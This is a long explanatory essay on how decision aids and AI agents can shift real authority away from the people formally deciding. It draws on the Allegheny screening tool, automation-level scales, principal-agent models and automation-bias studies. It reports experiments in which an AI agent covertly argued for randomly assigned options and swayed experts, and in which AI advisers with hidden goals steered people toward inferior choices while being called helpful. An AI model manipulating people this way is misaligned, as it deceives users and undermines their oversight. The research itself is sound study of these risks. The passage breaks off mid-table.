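# When algorithms built to assist people come to make their decisions

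## What decision aids do, and the argument that they take over

A decision aid is an algorithm that gives a person a score, ranking, alert or recommendation while the person formally decides. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and banks use such aids, usually in the hope that people will decide better with them. Critics have long worried that the aid can end up making the decision while the person merely approves it.

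The child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrates the worry that decision aids take over. When someone phones to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a caseworker to investigate the family, or to screen it out. Since August 2016, the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20 produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of data elements to predict how likely the child is to end up in foster care. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes the score as additional information for staff to use alongside their clinical judgement.

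For some reports, the software preselects a decision. If the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven years old, the screener sees a "low-risk protocol" notice with "screen out" already selected. A "high-risk protocol" selects "screen in". Supervisors can override these settings, and the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) notes that they regularly do. An earlier version of the tool had an automatic screen-in flag, which staff followed in 61 percent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). That summary describes the flag as a default that staff are not required to follow. But the county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls the top band "mandatory screen in" and states that staff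 must investigate. The department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) includes the question "Will caseworkers be afraid to 'defy the score?'"

### Where an aid enters a decision

*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) divides a decision system into a moderator that supervises the process and moves it along, a generator that analyses the data and builds feasible options, and a decider that picks one. How people and machines share these roles varies considerably with the form of the aid, although the word "aid" suggests a machine that helps with generating while a person does the rest.

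A score condenses the evidence into a single number and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Once an office adopts a cut-off, though, the score works much like a recommendation. A ranking has its effect earlier, when someone chooses which cases to look at. A fraud investigator who works down a list from the top may never open the files at the bottom, in which case the ranking determines what happens to those files even though it contains no recommendation.

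An alert comes after the person has already formed a view. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical case of a physician who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a painful knee injury. The system points out the diabetes and suggests that she reconsider. She can keep the prescription because the pain is acute and relief matters more, or change it because the patient never mentioned the diabetes. Either way, she made her own judgement before seeing the system's output, so any disagreement between them is visible.

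People usually see an algorithm's recommendation before they have formed their own answer. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) draws the sequence as data, algorithm, recommendation, human, decision, and asks how far an algorithm can steer the decision through recommendations alone. A default, like the Allegheny protocols, goes a little further than a recommendation because the answer is already in the form, so only disagreeing takes effort.

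The newest form of decision aid is the AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps and pauses now and then for the user's permission. The machine does most of the work, and the person only approves or refuses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that to approve properly, the user has to assess each step as an expert would, keep track of the agent's plan and foresee side effects, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

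### From Meehl to supervisory control

Much of the case for building decision aids goes back to *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, someone thinks the evidence over, perhaps with colleagues in a case conference. In the mechanical (or statistical) method, someone applies a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table. The rule can be crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess forecast how prisoners would do on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favor or against them.

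Meehl found 16 to 20 comparisons of the two methods, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the mechanical forecasts were about as good as the clinician's or better. His conclusion, which Pollock transcribes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, was still cautious, and he called for more work on where each method does best. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) was no longer cautious. Of 136 studies, 64 favoured the mechanical method, 64 came out roughly even and 8 favoured the clinician, even though in most of them the clinician had more information than the formula.

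That is a good reason to give a professional a formula, but less obviously a reason to leave the professional in charge. Grove and Meehl dismissed the reply that one can simply use both. In their example, an equation predicts that a dental school applicant called Jones will succeed, while the admissions committee, using the same information, expects Jones to struggle. The school cannot both admit and reject Jones. The same problem arises whenever a user disagrees with a decision aid. Which forecast prevails may then depend on the user's confidence, the rules of the office or the number of files still waiting.

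Engineers came to the same division of labour through their work on machines. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on undersea robot arms. An operator could store a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box, run them all with one button, and seize the controls if something went wrong. Sheridan called this supervisory control. The machine runs by itself for short stretches while a person monitors it, reprograms it and occasionally takes over. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), Sheridan's history of the field, describes three phases, the last of which ended in 1985 and was marked by the use of computers to aid and implement operators' decisions.

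In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank also set out a ten-level scale of automation. Most people now know it from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Here is the scale in paraphrase.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lays out the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
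| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Most decision aids sit somewhere between levels 2 and 5, where a person must choose or approve every action. But the scale describes how designers divide the work, and people may not behave as the design assumes. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Someone who receives a suggestion at level 4 may weigh the evidence differently from someone working alone at level 1. If that person approves every suggestion unread, a system designed for level 5 works like one several levels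 higher.

In supervisory control, the human supervises the machine. The fear is that decision aids reverse these roles. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) describe a partial reversal, an "empty cycle of oversight" in which organisations adopt an algorithm because human decisions need improving, then ask the same humans to catch its mistakes. The reversal goes further where the software also records each time someone departs from its advice and reports it to a manager. This is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers.

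### In the loop, on the loop, or no loop at all

The usual answer to this fear is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act or approve before the machine's output takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where human responses help to train the model. In machine learning, then, the phrase describes a way to improve the algorithm rather than a safeguard against it.

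Green and Chen proposed the term "algorithm in the loop" for systems that put the person at the centre and use the algorithm to improve that person's decisions. This changes what to measure, from the accuracy of the aid alone to the quality of the decisions people make with it. Natarajan and colleagues draw much the same distinction and suggest testing for it by removing the algorithm. A physician without alerts still prescribes, whereas a video recommender without its algorithm recommends nothing. However, their classification depends on who is supposed to be in control. They count a physician who selects and tailors a treatment plan from AI-generated candidates as a case of human control, but critics dispute how much control that physician really has.

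Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, prefer to ask what happens if the person does nothing. They call the person a "gate" if the process stops, and a "switch" if it continues and the person can only interrupt or redirect it. "Switch" is their reading of the phrase "human on the loop". On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the dividing line falls between level 5, where the computer waits for approval, and level 6, where it waits only to allow a veto. Under the Allegheny default, the person could be either, depending on whether a report moves forward when nobody acts on the form.

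This test is clear, but it leaves a lot out, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. A clerk whose sign-off is compulsory is fully in the loop even when approving every file unread. Baum and Laux say that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but never enough, because the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. They add that two people in the same causal position may differ in whether they form a judgement independently of the machine or through it.

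In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) want to drop the "in the loop" metaphor for most decision systems. They argue that Sheridan's early diagram of a remote-controlled machine contained a real loop because information flowed from the sensors to a controller and instructions flowed back to the motors. A decision system draws on information from many places, and the outcome does not normally return to them. The phrase also blurs two situations. A colleague who keeps someone "in the loop" passes on news and expects no action, while a person in a control loop is supposed to act. "Humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", is their name for using such language to make a system look better supervised than it is. They also reject "computers in the loop", the reversal that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman favoured, because it still implies a loop.

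The point about geometry will probably not stop lawyers and engineers from using the phrase every day. Wilson and colleagues would replace it with more useful questions about what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect.

### The argument in six steps

Critics often argue loosely that decision aids take over people's decisions. The full argument has six steps, and different evidence would count against each one.

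1. Decisions come to track the machine's output. *This is false if people choose an option about as often when the machine recommends the alternative as when it recommends that option.*
2. People accept the output without telling good output from bad. *This is false if they follow the machine much more often when it is right than when it is wrong.*
3. Where people would disagree, refusing is costly or there is no time. *This is false if people who disagree have time to say so, and override the machine without suffering for it.*
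4. Reliance weakens the ability to refuse later. *This is false if long-term users still work as well unaided, and catch as many of the machine's errors, as they did at the start.*
5. So the machine settles the choice while the person keeps the title. *This is false if outcomes still depend heavily on who is sitting at the desk.*
6. This is a loss worth preventing. *This is false if the people whom the decisions affect do at least as well, and somebody with actual control answers for the mistakes.*

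The fifth step is the argument's conclusion. It separates formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Heavy influence alone does not show that a person has lost real authority. A doctor who follows an excellent aid in 95 cases out of 100, and departs from it in the five where it is wrong, is still in control. The argument also needs a reason why the person's agreement means so little. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. The other is pressure to follow the machine, which affects even people who can see that it is wrong.

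Writers often treat these two reasons as one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a description of people who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do better. Training might help with the skills, but it will do little for someone with a minute per file. The same work mentions that people can also follow the computer's advice for an unrelated reason, to reduce their own responsibility.

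*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a way for decision aids to take over that would be harder to detect. A system can shift a person's attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgement itself, even while the person remains responsible for the final decision. The person then feels no disagreement to suppress, so counting overrides would miss the effect. The fourth step in the argument concerns lost ability, which Mitchell and colleagues summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". This loss matters because it would make the arrangement hard to undo, though it is not strictly needed to show that a machine settles the choice today.

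The last step is a value judgement, and people can reject it even if they accept all the others. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that they assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people cannot, such policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools and let vendors and agencies shift the blame onto front-line staff. Grove and Meehl instead saw the ethical risk in professionals overruling a formula that predicts better than they do, which gives patients and applicants worse decisions. From that point of view, transferring control to the machine could be an improvement.

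## Formal authority and real authority

Economists studied the gap between formal and real authority in firms long before people worried about it in software. In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled a boss who has formal authority, the right to decide, and a subordinate who may still have real authority, effective control over most of what the firm does. In their model, the subordinate can have this control even when nobody is lazy or dishonest.

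### Why a boss approves what she has not studied

The boss must choose one project from several, or none. At first she cannot tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. She and her subordinate can each study them, but studying takes effort and does not always produce an answer. If she finds out what each project is worth, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite. She accepts it because their interests partly overlap, so his choice gives her part of what her own favourite would have been worth, while refusing would leave her with nothing.

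Let E be the probability that the boss becomes informed, and e the probability that the subordinate does. The boss really decides in a share E of cases and the subordinate in a share (1 − E)e, though the organisation chart is the same for any values of E and e.

The model also explains how hard the boss will study. Let B be the value to her of her own favourite project, and let α be the fraction of B that she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite. Aghion and Tirole call α the congruence between the two. Her expected payoff is

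EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort.

When she learns the answer herself she gets B, and when she does not she expects αeB. Becoming informed is therefore worth (1 − αe)B to her, which shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or as their interests become more closely aligned.

An invented example shows how quickly control can move. Suppose α is 0.9 and her effort costs BE²/2, so that her best choice is E = 1 − αe. If the subordinate finds the answer half the time, she decides 55 percent of cases and he decides 22.5 percent. In the rest, neither knows enough to act. If he finds the answer 95 percent of the time, her share falls to 14.5 percent and his rises to 81 percent. Her payoff net of effort costs also rises, from about 0.60B to 0.87B.

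So giving up real authority can benefit the boss, but whether it does depends heavily on α, which she may misjudge. If she thinks her subordinate's interests are close to hers and they are not, she will keep approving projects that are worth much less than she believes. Since she has mostly stopped studying the projects, she will have few chances to notice.

### A machine as the subordinate

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this reasoning to the AI systems that companies buy to support their decisions. Real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it even while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park's examples include systems that sort incoming cases, suggest courses of action and summarise long material. All of these save the manager from studying the matter directly, which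 in Aghion and Tirole's model means a lower E, the manager's effort to become informed.

The comparison between software and a human subordinate is imperfect. A subordinate works harder when his boss accepts more of his proposals, which Aghion and Tirole consider a major reason for a boss to give up control. Software does not respond to that incentive. It also has no favourite project in the ordinary sense, although it may recommend some kinds of option much more readily than others. In commercial systems, those tendencies come largely from how the vendor trained the software.

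Park asks how far a customer can change them. A company can rewrite its instructions to the system, and its staff can phrase their questions differently, but neither can undo the training. Park calls the range of recommendations that remains reachable the "behavioural feasible set", and measures how far a system has to move from its usual behaviour using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a system recommends one of two options with probability p under neutral wording, then bringing it even to the point of indifference requires a shift of

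½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

This comes to 0.51 when p is 0.90, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999. In scenario experiments, Park also tested Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards chosen values. After that training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

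A manager who signs whatever such a system proposes therefore gives the vendor some real authority. Park calls this "stacked delegation". The manager can refuse any particular proposal but may be unable to get the system to propose the opposite.

### Measuring influence with a coin

Influence, control and formal authority are easy to confuse. Influence is how much more often people choose an option when the machine recommends it than when it recommends the alternative. Control is stronger than influence. A weather forecast influences whether people carry umbrellas but does not control that choice, because anyone can look out of the window and ignore the forecast. Formal authority is the right to decide, which someone can hold for years without using.

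Authority can also cover some actions and not others. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, point out that an AI "critic" in a research system may find a flaw without the authority to stop the work. They consider a person's approval substantive only if that person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it.

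Of the three, influence is the easiest to measure. Take a choice between two defensible options, A and B, and let a fair coin decide which one the machine favours. Then

influence = P(choose A when the machine favours A) − P(choose A when the machine favours B).

Because a coin flip set the recommendation, the facts of the case and the character of the person cannot explain a systematic gap between these two probabilities. An influence of zero means the recommendation makes no difference on average, and an influence of 1, or 100 percentage points, means everyone follows the recommendation.

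Researchers often report the rate of following instead, which sounds more impressive. Call the two probabilities a and b. Half the time the machine favours A, and people follow it with probability a. The other half it favours B, and they follow it with probability 1 − b. The overall rate is

½a + ½(1 − b) = (1 + influence)/2.

A machine that everyone ignored would still have a following rate of 50 percent. A rate of 86 percent corresponds to an influence of 72 points. Imagine 100 people, of whom 72 choose whatever the machine favours and 28 have an answer they will give regardless. The coin will agree with about 14 of those 28 by luck, and 72 plus 14 is 86. (This assumes that nobody picks an option just to spite the machine.)

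### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial with 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from correlations. The researchers wanted to know who makes the judgement calls when an expert works with an AI agent. Anthropic, which makes the agent and ran the study, published a summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). It describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

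Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. About 40 percent of the farms had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. It considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4 percent, but had not defined productivity. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, then submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

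They had to make four analytical decisions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the options, and *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report on the trial, gives how often they followed the AI's advice for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
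| How to weight the farms | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that did not | Compare levels of output, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those that enrolled | The whole membership | 81% |

Competent analysts could defend either option in each row. But each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 percent.

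For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly went against that choice. The analysts knew none of this. Across the four decisions, they followed the agent 86 percent of the time, an influence of 72 points (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 83).

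Many of them had probably not formed a view for the agent to change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77 percent of decisions. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 38 cases, the analyst had already taken a position. When the agent disagreed, 60 percent of those analysts switched, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 53 points. This is more troubling than the agent supplying a view where the analyst had none, because these analysts gave up their own judgement, but 38 cases are not many.

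It is also unclear how much this result depends on the adviser being an AI. KIberblick compares it to anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. A confident colleague who spoke first and argued for only one option might have had as much influence, but the trial had no group with a human adviser for comparison.

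The coin also determined whether the agent favoured rolling the service out or discontinuing it. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54 percent of analysts recommended one, against 36 percent when it did not. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated this smaller effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur in about 7 percent of such trials, which is above the usual 5 percent cut-off. The researchers also tested whether the agent led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, and that result was even less certain (23 points, p = 0.110). With 50 people making one recommendation each, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

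By that point the agent may not have needed to influence the recommendation directly. Once an analyst had an estimate, comparing it with the board's threshold left little room for judgement. In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Exploratory results deserve less trust than planned ones, but this one fits the way the task worked.

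In its economic research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This familiar division of labour looks less reassuring at Greenfields, where the choices about how to do the analysis largely determined what the board would hear.

### What the analysts said afterwards

When the analysts explained their choices after the task, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not simply forgotten what happened. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were about as confident as everyone else, averaging 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 73.

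These answers are less damning than they may look. The questionnaire asked why the analyst had chosen one option over the other, and a good argument is a good answer wherever it came from, just as people do not always cite the textbook that taught them an argument. An analyst who considered the agent's case and found it convincing could fairly call the conclusion her own. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

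Still, a reader of these explanations would hardly guess that a coin was involved. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The same is probably true of other influences. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed undergraduates, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

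### How far the trial generalises

Because the agent was instructed to argue for one side, the trial tested what an agent can do when it takes a position, which is not quite what agents normally do. But agents can favor some options without being told to. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. In ordinary use, no coin flip would split analysts between the two sides, and many of them might be nudged in the same direction.

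The trial used one task and synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agricultural economist with strong views on how to measure farm productivity might have been harder to influence. The researchers registered their analysis plan, which limits the scope for choosing a flattering analysis later, but only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations probably don't account for an effect of 72 points, but they matter more for the smaller results and for how far the finding extends to, say, doctors treating their own patients.

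Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes rather than 65. Because they chose to work this way, the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of analysts. If the agent does prevent that many errors, relying on it looks much like the trade-off the boss makes in Aghion and Tirole's model.

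### Would they have followed bad advice?

The trial cannot resolve this question because neither option was wrong. Selectivity is how much more often people follow a machine when it is right than when it is wrong, which differs from the machine's influence on a choice between two defensible options. An analyst might defer to the agent on how to weight the farms, because she sees little reason to prefer either option, and still object immediately if it used the wrong column of data.

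There is some evidence that experts behave like this. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a real company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test, but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts got less done, but they more often broke the problem into parts and closely checked the agent's output.

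In the Greenfields trial, by contrast, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Both samples are too small to show much about differences between kinds of people. But the two findings are compatible, because expertise helps someone recognise an invalid analysis much more than it helps them choose between two valid ones.

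Other people do follow bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated their options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option by a factor of roughly five to eight, and shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. Most participants still called them helpful. The experiment tested consumer and personal choices with advisers designed to promote inferior options, so its result cannot simply be added to the one from Greenfields, but it is a reason not to assume that people will ignore bad advice.

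### The judge who always agrees

Suppose a judge has to decide which defendants to release before trial. She reads each file, hears both sides and makes up her mind, and only then looks at the computer's risk score. Even if her decisions match the score in a thousand straight cases, the score has not influenced them, because she would have made the same decision if someone had reversed the recommendation in any of them. She has real authority as well as formal authority.

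Her colleague also agrees with every recommendation, so the court's statistics for the two judges are identical. But he signs whatever the score recommends without opening the file. If the recommendation were reversed, his decision would reverse too, so its influence on him is 100 points.

A judge who signs without reading the files still has the power to disagree, since he could start reading them tomorrow. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model keeps that power too. But it protects defendants only if something would prompt the judge to use it. One can test this by keeping the score fixed and changing the facts. If a file contained proof that the police had arrested the wrong man, a judge who read it would notice and act, but one who signed without reading would miss it, and his power to disagree would not help that defendant.

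Most judges presumably fall somewhere in between. A judge who sees the score first and then reads the file carefully may respond to both, so that changing either the score or the facts would change some of her decisions. Such a judge shares control with the algorithm, and a measured influence of 30 points is not enough to show whether she shares it wisely.

Agreement rates are a poor guide to a score's influence even without such extreme cases. If nine defendants in ten are obvious candidates for release, and the score recommends release for all of them, a sensible judge who has never seen the score will agree with it at least 90 percent of the time. Low agreement is just as ambiguous. If a coin toss had set the automatic flag that Allegheny County staff followed in 61 percent of cases, the flag's influence would be 22 percentage points. But the flag depended on the family's score, and the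 61 percent alone doesn't show how many of those families the staff would have investigated anyway.

Where an office uses a cut-off score, researchers can compare people who scored just above it with people who scored just below. The two groups should be nearly alike except for the recommendation, so a sudden change in decisions at the cut-off is evidence that the recommendation influenced them. This method avoids deciding at random whether an obviously harmless defendant goes to jail, which would be wrong.

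Suppose software picks five of 200 job applicants, and a manager interviews those five and chooses freely among them. The software has rejected 195 people she never considered. Its influence over her final choice still appears to be zero, because it does not rank the five or recommend any of them. To measure the influence of a shortlist, the coin flip has to come earlier and decide whether a borderline applicant makes the list. An applicant left off has no chance of getting the job unless the manager goes back to the full pool.

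In this case the manager and the software each make part of the decision. She has real authority over which of the five gets the job, and the software has real authority over who is excluded. How much that matters depends on whom the software removed. She has lost very little if it removed 195 people without the required licence, but if it removed 50 people she would have preferred to any of the five, she has lost a great deal and will probably never find out.

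### When a person only appears to decide

To people watching in court, a judge who signs without reading the file looks much like one who studies it. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) argue that the appearance of human influence matters in its own right. They sort decision systems into four types, according to whether a person has meaningful influence over particular cases and whether a person appears to.

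| | A person has meaningful influence | No person has meaningful influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity: a traditional court hearing | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk who can only read out the rules |
| **No person appears to be involved** | Faux automation: a delivery robot that distant workers steer | Full automation: a lottery |

A skeuomorph is a design feature left over from an older version of a thing, such as the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. People can be skeuomorphs too. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a driver who tries to register a car with an insurance card on her phone, and learns from the clerk that only a paper card will do. The clerk has no authority to override the rule, but the driver may think that a good enough argument will change the clerk's mind.

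People who wrongly believe that a person is considering their case have less reason to ask how the system works or to look for a real way to appeal. It is also harder for the public to debate whether to automate a decision when a person still seems to be making it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues see some legitimate reasons to have a person present a machine's conclusions. Many people would want a doctor to deliver a grave prognosis, for example, even if a machine had produced it.

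The clerk lacks the formal authority to change the outcome, while the judge who signs without reading has that authority but does not use it. Members of the public may be unable to tell the difference. Giving the clerk the power to make exceptions might solve the driver's problem, but the same remedy would not help with the judge, who already has that power.

The four-way scheme is less helpful for decision aids that leave a professional formally in charge. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues place tools that assist people who have "well-established decision-making power" under manifest humanity, citing medical imaging as an example. That may be right for many doctors, but a well-established right to decide is only formal authority. The analysts at Greenfields also had formal authority and could have rejected any of the agent's suggestions with a single sentence, yet the coin still determined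 what they chose on most of the analytical decisions.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues are concerned with how a system looks to the people it affects. The Greenfields trial raises the possibility that it looks much the same to the person in charge. An agency could not find out whether its software was making the decisions just by asking its staff, even if they all answered honestly.

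## Deference: accepting the machine's answer unchecked

Neither option at Greenfields was wrong, but ordinary decision aids make mistakes. A risk score can rate a harmless defendant as dangerous, and software that reads scans can miss a tumour. Keeping a person in charge is supposed to help in these cases, but only if the person notices the mistake.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist marks a harmless shadow as suspicious because the software flagged it. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Omissions are harder to guard against because there is no advice on the screen to question.

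The idea comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people flying simulated aircraft with an automated monitor. Participants missed events that the monitor failed to report, and some followed its wrong instructions even though other instruments contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts how researchers later documented the same bias in medicine.

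Complacency is a related problem, in which an operator stops monitoring the machine, believing that it can safely be left alone. As long as nothing fails, this can happen without any error or harm. Complacency tends to be worse when people have other work at the same time, because their attention goes to the tasks that the machine is not handling.

Trusting a machine is often reasonable. Trust is justified when it matches how well the machine has done on similar cases and would fall if the machine got worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine that underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner can compare the display with the clock and soon learns how far to believe it. But someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a document may never find out whether it was accurate.

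### Following good advice and following bad advice

Selectivity measures how well people separate the two:

selectivity = P(follow when the machine is right) − P(follow when the machine is wrong).

Two hypothetical caseworkers, Anna and Ben, each receive 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and each follows 80 of them. Anna follows 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Both rates are 80 percent, so her selectivity, the difference between them, is zero. Ben follows 78 of the right ones (97.5 percent) and 2 of the wrong ones (10 percent), so his selectivity is 87.5 percentage points. An office that counted only overrides would see no difference between them, although Anna follows eight times as many wrong recommendations.

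Selectivity can mislead too. A person who accepts everything has a selectivity of zero, but if the machine is right 99 times in 100, accepting everything may be the best policy. A competent doctor who never looks at the machine's suggestions will still agree with more of the right ones than of the wrong ones, because the doctor is often right. The most informative experiments therefore include people who work without the aid.

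### Judging a risk score

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested whether people can tell when to trust a risk score. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one experiment, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real cases and earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

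Some participants worked alone. The others saw a statistical model's prediction in one of five formats: as a plain number, as an answer already filled in, with an explanation, after they had made their own estimate, or with the true outcome revealed after each case. Nearly every format made people more accurate than those working alone, but their ratings of the model's accuracy never rose with its actual accuracy, and in some conditions fell as it rose. People who were more confident in their own decisions did not make better ones.

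Green and Chen also checked whether participants relied on the model more when its predictions were more accurate. Across five formats and two settings, they did so in only one case, loans with explanations. In three of the pretrial formats, participants relied on the model less when it was more accurate.

Some of the selectivity that Green and Chen looked for was probably impossible. If a model gives a defendant a 30 percent chance of breaking the terms of release, and the defendant then disappears, the estimate was not necessarily wrong, since about three in ten such defendants should break the terms. The scoring rule still counts the estimate as a poor prediction, and the defendants' profiles may not show which of them will break the terms.

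That does not explain the study's findings about race. When the model's prediction was shown as a plain number and was higher than the estimates of unaided participants, it moved people's estimates halfway to its figure for black defendants, but only 12 percent of the way for white defendants. People were treating some of the model's predictions as more credible than others, but they did so according to the defendant's race. Asking them to make their own estimate first cut this gap from 38 percentage points to 7 and produced the most accurate estimates of any format.

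### Radiologists and the missing mark

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested trained professionals rather than Mechanical Turk workers. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. They rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

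| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Lowest possible selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 0 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6 points |
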